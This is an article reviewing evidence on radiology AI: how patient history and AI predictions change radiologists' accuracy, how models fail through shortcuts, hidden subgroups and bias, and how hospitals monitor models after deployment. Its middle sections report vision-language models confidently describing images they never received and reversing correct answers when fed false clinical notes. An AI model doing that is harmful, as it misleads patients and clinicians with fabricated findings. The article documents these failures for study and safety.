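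A history can also mislead. Doubilet and Herman gave readers seven chest X-rays with subtle abnormalities. The detection rate rose from 38 to 84 percent when the history suggested the abnormality, but all nine false findings that readers reported were also suggested by the history. Babcook and colleagues attached a history of bronchiolitis, an infection of the small airways, to equivocal X-rays of healthy children, and radiologists then reported more signs of disease. In a study of 50 CT scans by Leslie and colleagues, 19 of 100 reports changed after the radiologist saw the request, mostly for the better. In five cases the request contained incorrect information, and in three of these the report became less accurate.

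Most of these experiments are small, and many are old. Castillo and colleagues gave them a median score of 4 on a nine-point quality scale.

### An experiment with 227 radiologists

A much bigger experiment tested history and AI together. Agarwal and colleagues, including Pranav Rajpurkar, who had worked on CheXNet, recruited 227 radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals. The radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. For each patient, they saw the X-ray alone, with an AI's predictions, with the clinical history, or with both. The history consisted of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, CheXpert, had been trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and gave a probability for each finding. The radiologists knew that it used only the image.

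The team ran the experiment in three ways. In the first, 159 radiologists each read 60 patients, 15 under each condition, and never saw the same patient twice. In the second, 33 radiologists at VinMec, a Vietnamese hospital group, read 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient so they would forget the earlier ones. In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 patients without AI and then again with it. The second and third versions show how seeing the AI's prediction changes a radiologist's opinion about the same patient.

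For each finding, the radiologist gave a probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Five experienced chest radiologists from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York set the reference answer. A finding counted as present if their average probability was above 50 percent. A radiologist who gave 30 percent to a finding that the panel considered present had an error of 0.7. The main analysis covers two broad findings, lung opacities and abnormalities of the heart and the center of the chest.

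The average error was 0.22, and access to the history reduced it by 4.0 percent, or about 0.01. The improvement was small but statistically significant, so the history contained some useful information that the radiologists could not get from the image.

The AI's predictions produced no significant improvement on average, with or without the history, even though the AI's AUC of 0.85 was higher than that of 78 percent of the radiologists. When the radiologists could see the predictions, their probabilities moved about 18 percent closer to the AI's, and they took about 4 percent longer per patient.

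The history result may understate or overstate how much a patient's record helps. None of the 324 patients had an earlier X-ray, so the experiment didn't test the value of comparison scans, and a radiologist with the full record might gain more than 4 percent. But the Mount Sinai panel also saw the history, so a radiologist who had read the same notes would tend to agree with the panel more often, even if the notes had misled all of them.

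The researchers have released their data under the name Collab-CXR. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) used it to analyze 314,400 probabilities, covering all 15 findings for which the AI made predictions. When any probability above 50 percent was counted as a yes, radiologists agreed with the panel 90.1 percent of the time without AI and 90.6 percent with it. Individual radiologists differed widely from one another, and *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) examined these differences in the same data.

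### Why the AI's predictions did not help on average

The AI helped when it was confident that a finding was absent, and did harm when its probability was somewhere in the middle. The two effects roughly canceled out. Someone who followed Bayes' rule would not get worse from seeing an extra prediction, since at worst they could disregard it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore built a model of how radiologists combine the AI's opinion with their own:

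log(final odds) = *b* × log(AI factor) + *d* × log(own odds)

The radiologist forms their own odds without AI, from the X-ray and any available history. The AI factor is how many times more common the AI's prediction is among patients with the finding than among patients without it. In the pneumonia example, it is 9. A perfect reader gives both terms full weight, so *b* and *d* are both 1.

A perfect reader also calculates the AI factor correctly. This is hard because the radiologist's opinion and the AI's output are based on the same X-ray, so they partly reflect the same information. The correct factor comes from comparing only patients about whom this radiologist would have had the same opinion.

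Suppose 10 percent of patients have an opacity. For one patient, a radiologist puts the probability at 60 percent, or odds of 1.5, and the AI puts it at 30 percent. On its own, the AI's prediction is evidence for an opacity, because it raises the odds from 0.11 for an average patient to 0.43, a factor of 3.9. But when a radiologist sees a likely opacity and it is really there, the AI usually detects it too and gives a higher probability. Among patients like this one, a prediction as low as 30 percent may be twice as common when there is no opacity. The radiologist should then multiply the odds of 1.5 by 0.5, which gives 0.75, or a probability of 43 percent.

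The radiologists in the experiment departed from this ideal in two ways. First, they gave the AI too little weight compared with their own opinion, which is automation neglect. The team estimated *b* at 0.26 and *d* at 0.88. Second, the model fitted best under the assumption that radiologists treated the AI as an independent source and used the factor for its prediction alone. In the example, the final odds would be 3.9 to the power 0.26, times 1.5 to the power 0.88, which is about 2. The radiologist would therefore raise the probability from 60 to 67 percent, when it should have fallen to 43 percent.

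Automation neglect alone cannot explain this. A radiologist who used the correct factor but gave it too little weight would still move in the right direction, only not far enough. In the example, automation neglect even makes the error smaller, because a radiologist who ignored the overlap and gave both terms full weight would end up at 85 percent. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would therefore make some of their decisions worse unless they also learned to allow for the overlap.

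The measured errors follow the same pattern. In 22.5 percent of the readings, the AI's prediction taken alone pointed the wrong way, given what the radiologist already thought, and seeing it increased the average error by 0.042. In another 25.1 percent, it pointed the right way without overstating the evidence, and the error fell by 0.095. In the rest, it pointed the right way but too strongly, and the error rose by 0.032. The team registered the experiment in advance but not this model, so the explanation is less secure than the finding that AI did not help on average.

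A statistical formula that combined the AI's predictions with the opinions of radiologists who had the patient history but not the AI reached an AUC of 0.88, higher than that of 86 percent of the radiologists. The history and the radiologists' own reading add something to the AI's predictions, but people didn't combine them well, so a good deal of accuracy is lost.

### Dividing the cases

If radiologists are bad at combining the AI's prediction with their own judgment, it may be better not to show them the prediction. Agarwal and colleagues worked out who should check each X-ray for opacities: the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. They assumed a radiologist's time costs $10 per patient and the AI costs nothing, and they varied the cost of missing an opacity.

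When a miss costs less than $100, the AI should decide nearly all cases. As the cost rises, the share of cases that should go to a radiologist rises too, but levels off at 51 percent. The AI is accurate enough when it is confident that there is no opacity, but radiologists do better when it is uncertain. Radiologists should read most of their cases without the AI's prediction. The division of cases with the fewest costly mistakes would do better than radiologists alone and save $4.90 of the $10. The team concludes that radiologists should mostly work "next to as opposed to with AI."

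This is a strong conclusion to draw from one finding. A doctor who orders a chest X-ray usually wants to know about everything on it, and if a radiologist has to open the image anyway to check the ribs and the heart, letting the AI decide about opacities saves little time. The radiologists also had only a short introduction to the AI, with 50 example cases. The team calculates that if radiologists correctly combined the AI's opinion with their own, far more cases should go to a radiologist using AI. Months of practice or better training might bring them closer to that. A stronger model than CheXpert would presumably increase the share of cases that the AI should decide alone.

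There are other options besides showing or hiding the AI's prediction. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns from past human decisions when to consult a person and how to present the AI's output. It can adjust to changes in the cost of a consultation without retraining. In three tests, one of which used recorded decisions by radiologists working with AI, it matched or outperformed the comparison policies.

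### Giving models the record

CheXpert had no access to the patient's history because a large collection of notes is much harder to assemble than one of images. Under US privacy rules, someone has to check written records by hand before researchers can share them. This obstacle could disappear, particularly for developers who work inside a hospital. In *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, a program accurately predicted the findings on a future X-ray from earlier notes, so estimating a pretest probability doesn't require a radiologist.

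Some developers now include patient history when training image models. *Seeing Like Radiologists* (2026) presents CoGaze, a chest X-ray model that learns from the clinical context and from recordings of where radiologists look on an image. It did better than earlier models at writing reports, classifying diseases and other tasks. Because CoGaze combines several kinds of information, these overall gains don't show how much the history contributed.

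*MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested the effect of context more directly. It asked ten vision-language models to label 240 chest X-rays from a list of 12 options, so guessing would be right about 8 percent of the time. Each model saw each X-ray alone and then again with one extra item, such as the reason for the scan, an earlier report, an earlier X-ray or a draft note on the current image. Some items were genuine. For others, a radiologist rewrote the text to suggest a different, plausible finding, or chose an earlier X-ray from another patient who had that finding.

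| What the model saw | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray alone | 30.4% | 28.3% | 21.2% |
| With the true reason for the scan | 37.1% | 30.8% | 31.7% |
| With a true earlier report | 41.2% | 34.2% | 35.0% |
| With the patient's earlier X-ray | 30.8% | 28.7% | 14.2% |
| With a false reason for the scan | 27.9% | 25.8% | 20.4% |
| With a false earlier report | 15.4% | 21.7% | 11.2% |
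| With a false draft note | 10.8% | 10.4% | 11.7% |

The true reason for the scan and the true earlier report improved all three models' accuracy by 2.5 to 13.8 percentage points, but none of them got half of the X-rays right. The earlier X-ray, which a radiologist would routinely compare with the new one, hardly helped GPT-5.5 or Gemini and made Claude worse. The test may have understated the value of the earlier X-ray, because the task was to identify which finding was present, not whether anything had changed.

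False text often made the models change correct answers. Lee and colleagues looked at the cases that each model had answered correctly from the image alone. Averaged over the ten models, a false draft note overturned 78 percent of these answers, and 85 percent of the new answers were the finding the note had suggested. False earlier reports overturned 61 percent, and false reasons for the scan overturned 46 percent. An X-ray from another patient overturned 36 percent, but the new answers varied and seldom matched that patient's finding. Even a true earlier report overturned 28 percent.

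Some of these correct answers must have been lucky guesses, which change easily. The percentages are based on only 20 to 86 answers per model because the models got so few X-rays right from the image alone. The models also had to reply with a single letter and could not say that the note and the image disagreed. When the researchers warned GPT-5.5 about possible conflicts in the prompt, false text changed its answers less often. A hospital could presumably add a similar warning, and newer models may need less of one.

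A second experiment found even greater reliance on text. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, asked eight models whether each of 1,000 chest X-rays was normal or abnormal. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were both right 83 percent of the time, whether they had the image and accompanying text or the text alone. With the image alone, they were right only 67 and 68 percent of the time. When the researchers swapped in text from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, accuracy fell to 18 and 17 percent. When they kept the text and swapped the image, the models mostly gave the same answer as before. Instructing models to prioritize the image made no meaningful difference.

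How bad this is depends on what the text was. Restrepo and colleagues describe it in some places as the reason for the scan and the patient's history, and in others as the radiology report. If it was a report on the same X-ray, it would have contained the answer, and relying on it would have been sensible until the researchers switched it. If it was only the history, the models' answers were largely guesses based on the patient's background, with little use of the image.

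The same team tested whether a long record confuses models. They added up to five invented earlier reports, including a brain MRI, a knee X-ray and one chest X-ray, all worded to suggest the opposite of the correct answer. GPT-5's score fell only from 86 to 84 percent and Gemini 3 Pro's from 86 to 85, while that of LLaVA 1.5, an older open model, fell from 79 to 66. The best models can evidently ignore much irrelevant history. They have more trouble when text that appears to describe the current image is wrong.

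Radiologists make the same kind of mistake, as the false bronchiolitis histories showed. Neither of these experiments gave the conflicting records to radiologists, so we can't tell how much more easily the models are misled. A radiologist who suspects that a note belongs to another patient can phone the doctor who wrote it, whereas the models in these tests had to answer using only the information they were given.

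The history that radiologists receive is often incomplete. Castillo's review describes a study by Lacson and colleagues that compared 315 requests for spine MRI and abdominal CT with the doctors' notes. In 43 percent of cases, something missing or wrong in the request could have affected the interpretation. In the Chris Hani Baragwanath survey, 72 percent of radiologists were dissatisfied with the histories they received. A model could have an advantage here because it can search years of notes in seconds, while a radiologist with a long worklist may read only the request.

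Other information never gets into the notes. Doshi and colleagues gave 100 patients with abdominal pain a questionnaire about where it hurt and what operations they had had. With the answers, one radiologist found the cause of the pain in seven more patients and another in four more. In a study by Maizlin and Somers, the technologists who took the images asked patients what their symptoms were and when they had started. Radiologists judged the added notes important in 173 of 250 cases. In both studies the radiologists got the information from a form or a colleague, and a model could have been given it the same way.

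## How do image-reading models fail, and which failures go unseen?

Giving a model the patient's record would not fix faults in the way it reads the image. A radiologist can recognize some of the resulting errors by looking at the scan, such as a report of a mass where there is none. Others show up only as patterns across many scans, such as a model missing more disease in women than in men. Others stay hidden until a biopsy or a later illness reveals what the patient had.

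Having a person check a model's output protects patients only from errors the person can recognize on that scan. A radiologist who reads every scan in full may correct some mistakes that are part of a wider pattern, but would have no way of knowing the pattern exists.

### Errors visible on a single scan

One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding, because metal leaves bright streaks on a CT scan and fresh blood is also bright. This is an anecdote, with no figure for how often it happens. The error probably occurs because developers usually leave blurry, dark or oddly angled images out of training sets, so models learn mostly from clean pictures. A radiologist can recognize staples at a glance, so the error wastes time but should rarely harm the patient.

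A model also cannot report diseases that its developers did not include. A lung nodule detector works as designed when it gives a low score to a scan that shows a broken rib but no nodule. Even RADAR, which checks for 146 findings, cannot report any others. Someone may mistake the absence of a flag for evidence that the patient is well.

The same problem arises when a hospital uses a model on the wrong patients. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (Royal College of Radiologists, 2026), which is guidance for British hospitals, gives a hypothetical example. A child with bleeding in the brain has a CT scan at a hospital where software moves urgent head scans up the worklist. The software is only for adults and doesn't flag the scan. The radiographer who takes the images notices the bleeding but assumes the software will flag it, so the report comes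 several hours late.

In 2022 the American College of Radiology warned the public about an AI tool that had failed to detect bleeding in a child's brain. For 41 percent of AI devices in radiology, it is unclear whether the device is appropriate for children, according to work by Kelly and colleagues cited in the British guidance.

### Descriptions of images that are not there

Vision-language models can describe something that is not in the image, or even describe an image they were never given. They produce words that are probable given both the image and the question, so a question about a mass makes an answer about a mass more probable.

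In *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues asked models questions about images in 20 subject areas without providing the images. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the missing images more than 60 percent of the time on average. With the extra instructions that testers commonly add, most models did so 90 to 100 percent of the time.

The team then asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from a chest X-ray that did not exist, and did the same for four other kinds of image. "Normal" was a common answer, but more of the answers named a disease. Some named heart attacks or melanoma, which would call for urgent action. A patient whose upload had failed could therefore get a frightening diagnosis from a model that had received no image.

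In *Detect Before You Leap* (2026), researchers gave InternVL3-38B, a model with downloadable weights, a medical question and a blank image. Its answer described a large mass "emanating from the pituitary gland," and it gave the same answer with an unrelated image. Software can easily detect a blank image because the pixels don't vary, and the paper's method also checks whether the image fits the question. For models that were poor at judging that fit on their own, the combined checks correctly sorted images into related, unrelated and blank 84.5 to 88.4 percent of the time.

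Such checks don't help if the right image is present but has little effect on the answer. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by asking the same yes-or-no question about different X-rays. A model that correctly answers yes when asked whether an X-ray shows fluid around the lung should answer no when the researchers substitute an X-ray without fluid. LLaVA-Med, a medical model, answered yes to every question regardless of the image. Three other vision-language models changed only about half of their correct answers when the X-ray changed.

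Misreading the second X-ray would have the same effect, so these three models did not necessarily ignore the image half of the time. They changed only 22 to 26 percent of their answers when the second X-ray had the same correct answer as the original, so the image had some influence.

Ordinary accuracy scores can hide this fault. On one set of questions where the finding was always present, a language model that never received the X-rays scored 91.8 percent. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers from a large chest X-ray benchmark. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat the leading vision-language models and outscored radiologists by more than 10 percent on average, without any images. On a fairer test, a balanced set of 200 cases, two of the radiologists in the Lotfinia study were right 86 and 82 percent of the time, while the models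 were right 50 to 73 percent of the time.

The leading models in *Mirage* date from 2025, and Lotfinia and colleagues tested only models with downloadable weights, so today's best models may do better. If a model reports a pituitary mass that isn't there, a radiologist with the scan open can see the mistake. A false report of a slightly enlarged heart would be harder to rule out. Whether busy radiologists notice such errors is a separate question.

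### Losing accuracy at a new hospital

Distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on, is much harder to notice on one scan. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reported an early test with 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network in Indiana. A model trained on X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai to detect pneumonia had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two hospitals, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

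The higher figure was misleading even for the hospitals it came from. At Mount Sinai, 34.2 percent of the X-rays were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2 percent at NIH. About nine in ten pneumonia X-rays came from Mount Sinai, and about eight in ten of the others came from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH one, without using anything in the lungs, gives an AUC of 0.861.

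A network can learn this rule because it can tell the hospitals apart. The team trained another network to identify the hospital, and it did so correctly for more than 99.9 percent of X-rays from each of the two. One clue was the metal token that technologists place beside the patient to mark left or right, but the network could also identify the hospital from most other parts of the image. When the team scored the pneumonia model on each hospital separately, its AUC fell to 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

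To test this explanation, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5 percent.

| Pneumonia in the training set | AUC at the training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both hospitals | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% at Mount Sinai, 1% at NIH | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

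As the hospital became a more useful clue, the model performed better on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on and worse on those from elsewhere. The Indiana figures are rough because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia. In two of the study's five main comparisons, accuracy at the outside hospital was not significantly lower.

Training a model on one hospital's own scans may not solve the problem. Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used portable machines from different manufacturers, and a network told their X-rays apart every time. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so the make of the machine was a clue to the diagnosis there too.

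A radiologist in Indiana would have seen the model make mistakes, but every model makes some, so finding the drop in accuracy required testing it on local X-rays with known answers. Many developers still provide little evidence of this kind. Mousa reports that 38 percent of the 2024 models whose developers gave the number of test sites had been tested on data from a single hospital. But the problem may be shrinking for models with large training sets, since RADAR lost little accuracy at other hospitals.

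### Shortcuts

The metal token at Mount Sinai is an example of a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. Shortcuts were a serious problem in the first AI models for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built models the way several developers of those first models had. They took 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, mostly from figures in scientific articles and from websites, and 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two collections therefore predicted the label.

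The models did well on new X-rays from the same collections but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain. To find out why, the team changed the images by hand. In one pair of X-rays, they swapped the markers for left and right. The model's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the patient without the disease and fell by a factor of nearly 300 for the patient who had it. Moving another patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 X-rays, raised the odds about 700-fold. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects.

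Testing at another hospital doesn't expose every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that patient positioning also differed between the Spanish X-rays with and without COVID-19, so the models could still get some answers right there by relying on positioning. They concluded that only a minority of the models' performance came from real signs of the disease.

A model can also use signs of treatment as a shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets out the trapped air. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, tested Zech's copy of CheXNet. Its AUC for collapsed lung was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without one. Drains were visible in 80 percent of the test X-rays that showed a collapsed lung, so the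 overall figure mostly reflected patients whose doctors already knew the diagnosis. The model did worse on patients without a drain, for whom a flag would have been most useful because an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal.

A radiologist discovered this by reviewing the model's mistakes and noticing that many of the missed patients had no drain. Anyone who saw only one of these X-rays could have corrected the miss, but would have had no reason to suspect that drains were involved.

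### Weak subgroups behind a good average

A single label can cover several different groups of patients, and a model may do badly on some of them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification, and it can happen even when the model hasn't learned a shortcut. They examined a hip fracture model with an excellent AUC of 0.994. It caught 98.1 percent of all 643 fractures but only 90.0 percent of the 38 subtle ones, which made up 6 percent of the total and roughly a third of the misses. These are presumably the fractures on which a doctor would most want a second opinion.

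The study tried three ways of finding weak subgroups. An expert can list and label the subgroups in advance, but may leave out an important one. An expert can also look through the model's errors for a shared feature, as with the drains, but may overlook a rare pattern. A program can also sort images into clusters by the model's internal features, so that researchers can compare error rates. For collapsed lungs, only 17 percent of the images in the cluster with many errors showed a drain, compared with 84 percent in the cluster with few. The same program found no useful clusters in a collection of bone X-rays. All three methods require test images whose correct answers are known.

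Hidden failures are still hard to find. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the groups on which models fail often don't match the patient data that developers have, such as age and sex. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) explains how clustering can miss failures too. Training encourages a network to discard differences that don't help to predict the label, such as small variations in how a machine produced the image. If those variations cause errors, the affected images may be scattered across the clusters, so that no cluster stands out.

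### Underdiagnosis by patient group

Even when hospitals record the relevant group, nobody may have checked the model's errors for it. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on three public collections totaling 707,626 chest X-rays. They measured how often the models labeled sick patients "no finding," meaning no sign of disease.

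In the collection that recorded race and insurance, the models more often called sick patients healthy if they were women, under 20, Black or Hispanic, or on Medicaid. The rate was often higher still for people in two of these groups. The models also raised fewer false alarms for the same groups, so their errors leaned toward calling these patients healthy rather than being more common in both directions.

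Part of the cause may be that the doctors whose reports supplied the labels had also underdiagnosed these groups. The pattern differed in the NIH collection, where men and people over 80 had the highest rates of underdiagnosis, though the collection contained few people over 80.

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared three radiologists with CheXzero, a vision-language model that learned from X-rays and reports without separate labels. On 666 X-rays, CheXzero was about as accurate as the radiologists, or more accurate, for three findings, with AUCs between 0.917 and 0.938. But its miss rates differed more between groups of patients than the radiologists' did. In a Spanish collection, its miss rates for women and men differed by more than 5 percentage points for 31 of 48 findings. The largest gap was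 24.1 points, for multiple nodules, though only 102 images showed that finding.

Some of these gaps may come from using one threshold for everybody. A hospital could set a separate threshold for each group, but Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues warn that the right threshold is hard to estimate for small groups and that racial categories have unclear boundaries.

A radiologist reading scans one at a time can't see that a model misses disease more often in one group of patients than in another. Even sorting the scans by race would be almost impossible by eye. Yang and colleagues could predict whether a patient was Black from CheXzero's internal features with an AUC of 0.78, while three experienced radiologists identified race only slightly better than chance. To detect a difference in miss rates, a hospital would have to link the model's results to its patient records and to reliable diagnoses.

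### Errors that only later evidence reveals

Sometimes the model and the radiologist both miss a tumor because it is too small or too faint. Comparing the model's results with the radiologists' reports would not reveal this error, however many scans a hospital collected, because the two agree. If both flag a harmless spot as suspicious, that error also goes unseen until a pathologist examines the tissue.

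Misses take longer to discover than false alarms. A patient with a suspicious finding usually has another scan or a biopsy, so the truth may be known within weeks. A patient with a clear result goes home, and a missed tumor may cause symptoms only months or years later. The diagnosis may then be made at a different hospital, and someone has to connect it with the old scan. A slow-growing tumor may never be found. Hospitals therefore tend to know much more about a model's false alarms than about its misses.

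### A fall in sensitivity that nobody notices

Suppose a hospital uses a model to read scans from 10,000 patients a month, 100 of whom have the disease. The model detects 90 percent of these cases and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 9,900 patients. Then the hospital changes a setting on its scanners, and the detection rate falls to 80 percent while the false-alarm rate stays the same.

| | Before | After |
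|---|---|---|
| Diseased patients flagged | 90 | 80 |
| Diseased patients missed | 10 | 20 |
| False alarms | 495 | 495 |
| Total flags | 585 | 575 |

The number of missed patients has doubled, but the number of flags has fallen by less than 2 percent. Chance typically moves the monthly total up or down by about 23, so nobody would notice a drop of 10. The hospital would need about 220,000 scans, nearly two years' worth, before the drop was twice as large as the usual chance variation. Even then, a small rise in the number of diseased patients, from 100 to 113 a month, could hide the drop by bringing the total back to 585.

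A rise in false alarms is much easier to notice. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a breast screening site where a software upgrade to the mammography system changed the contrast and processing of the images. The share of studies the AI flagged tripled to nearly 50 percent. Staff noticed, and a new threshold for the upgraded software solved the problem. If the upgrade had lowered the scores instead, the AI would have flagged fewer women, and the first effect on staff would have been a lighter workload.

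### Monitoring after deployment

Hospitals can look for such changes by regularly checking models in use. The college recommends that a department first list its AI products and their software versions, then audit their results against the best available evidence. That evidence is ideally pathology or the patient's outcome, but it may have to be the radiologist's report.

A department can run software for detecting collapsed lungs in "shadow mode," with the results hidden from doctors. A program searches the radiologists' reports for mentions of collapsed lungs, and an expert reviews each case where the report and the software disagree. The department repeats the audit after doctors start using the software. If the rate of disagreement rose from 3 percent in one audit to 8 percent in the next, the department would look into the cause.

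Independent radiologist reports would make the example's fall in sensitivity easy to detect. If radiologists found all 100 diseased patients, the hospital would see the model's misses rise from 10 to 20, well beyond the chance variation of about 3. If the radiologists saw the AI's output and relied on it, though, they might miss some of the same patients, and the audit would undercount the model's misses.

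Radiologists correct a model's individual errors, and their reports also provide the evidence that the model still works. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that hospitals lose this check when AI reports scans alone, and suggests that radiologists re-read a random sample of the X-rays that the AI reports as normal.

The sample would have to be large. In the example, the model clears about 9,400 patients a month. A sample of 500 would contain an average of about 0.5 missed patients before the change and 1 after it, too few to tell the difference. A sample of 5,000 would contain about 5 before and 11 after, which might be enough to raise suspicion, but radiologists would then be reading more than half of the scans the AI was supposed to spare them. A hospital could collect a smaller sample each month, but it would find the problem later.

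Another method is to monitor the model's input data, which doesn't require knowing who is ill. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model at Clalit Health Services in Israel that predicted which patients were likely to need hospital care. In mid-2023, Clalit's monitoring system detected a shift in the values of one blood test. That test had little weight in the model, but a similar shift in a more heavily weighted test could have affected the predictions.

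Images are harder to monitor than a blood test result, which is a single number. A program can measure how much new images differ from the training images and raise an alarm when the difference is large. But according to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, subtle changes in how a machine takes the images can reduce accuracy without setting off the alarm. Presumably, the alarm can also go off over a change that doesn't affect the model's results.

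Good monitoring also needs information from the developer and from doctors. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a system in which every model has a label listing its intended patients, known failures, and accuracy by age, sex, race and type of scan. Doctors can mark a result as wrong, enter the correct one and note poor image quality. The system tracks accuracy separately for each group, which could reveal underdiagnosis that overall accuracy would not show.

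### How many hospitals monitor their AI

Few hospitals seem to do anything this thorough. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) reports a 2022 survey of US hospitals. Among those using FDA-cleared imaging AI, 31 percent monitored it at set intervals, 34 percent did so periodically or when problems arose, and 23 percent did not monitor it at all. Only 26 percent had tested all their tools on images from their own patients. A hospital that waits for problems to arise would notice if a tool began flagging three times as many scans, but probably not if it began missing twice as many findings.

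Hospitals use much more AI now than in 2022, so these figures may be out of date. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and still found too little continuous monitoring, though it covered all kinds of hospital AI, not just imaging.

Ten of the participants interviewed for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* weren't monitoring AI at all, largely because many of their projects were still at an early stage. A common method among the others was to compare AI results with radiology reports by hand. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* similarly describes current monitoring as often manual and ad hoc, and as a reaction to problems already noticed.

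Large centers are doing more to monitor their models. The Mayo Clinic uses 17 of its own radiology algorithms and recently increased its monitoring of them, but *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) found few published reports of practical experience to learn from. Smaller hospitals can get some help from the American College of Radiology programs listed in *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*, including Assess-AI, which tracks how algorithms perform in real use. Even so, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) concludes that community hospitals largely lack practical tools for checking a model after installing it.

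Monitoring AI also takes up some of the time it is supposed to save. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *More work than relief*, a Royal College of Radiologists census found that 75 percent of British radiology departments used AI in 2025, but that it had not reduced radiologists' overall workload. One reason was the time they spent introducing, monitoring and evaluating it.

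## Do radiologists catch the AI's errors, and does it catch theirs?

Radiologists and AI each catch some abnormalities the other misses, so together they could do much better than either alone. The gain is smaller in practice because radiologists reject some of the AI's correct findings and accept some of its wrong ones. Few studies of daily hospital work can count these mistakes, because doing so requires an independent check on who was right.

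### How often radiologists err alone

Radiologists make an error that could matter to the patient in roughly one report out of 20. One estimate comes from a study the company Aidoc released in November 2026 on AI-drafted reports. Specialists graded reports on more than 20,000 CT scans and chest X-rays. When radiologists worked without the AI, the specialists found a discrepancy likely to be clinically important in 4.4 percent of CT reports and 4.8 percent of X-ray reports, according to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026). Some of these discrepancies are probably differences of opinion, and sometimes the specialist may have been wrong.

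The chance of missing a disease that is present can be much higher. Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026) describes how researchers checked 3,856 CT scans of blood vessels from Northwell Health, a New York hospital group, for brain aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst. An AI found 55 aneurysm cases that radiologists had not reported. These were 28 percent of the known cases but only 1.4 percent of the scans, because most patients had no aneurysm.

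Individual radiologists also differ widely in accuracy. In Yu and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment, which tested patient history and AI together, radiologists' sensitivity without AI ranged from 20.0 to 92.7 percent and their specificity from 81.5 to 99.2 percent. Part of this spread comes from radiologists having different thresholds for reporting a finding.

### The arithmetic of two readers

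Suppose 100 patients have cancer. A radiologist misses 20 of the cancers, and an AI misses 15. If the misses are independent, the cancers the radiologist misses are no harder than usual for the AI, so it also misses 15 percent of those 20, or 3.

| | AI finds it | AI misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist finds it | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Radiologist misses it | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

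A radiologist who accepted all 17 useful flags and kept to her own opinion on the 12 cancers that only she found would miss just 3 cancers. But she doesn't know which flags are useful. Suppose she dismisses half of the 17, missing 8 or 9 cancers, and wrongly trusts the AI's clear result on a third of the 12, missing another 4. With the 3 that neither found, she misses 15 or 16 in total. That is fewer than the 20 she misses alone, but no better than the 15 the AI misses alone.

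*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) defines synergy as a person and an AI together being more accurate than either alone. If the pair always keeps an answer on which both agree, the paper's definitions imply that the pair is more accurate than the AI only if the person corrects more of the AI's errors than they introduce by rejecting its correct answers. In the example, the radiologist catches 8 of the cancers that the AI missed but rejects an average of 8.5 that it found.

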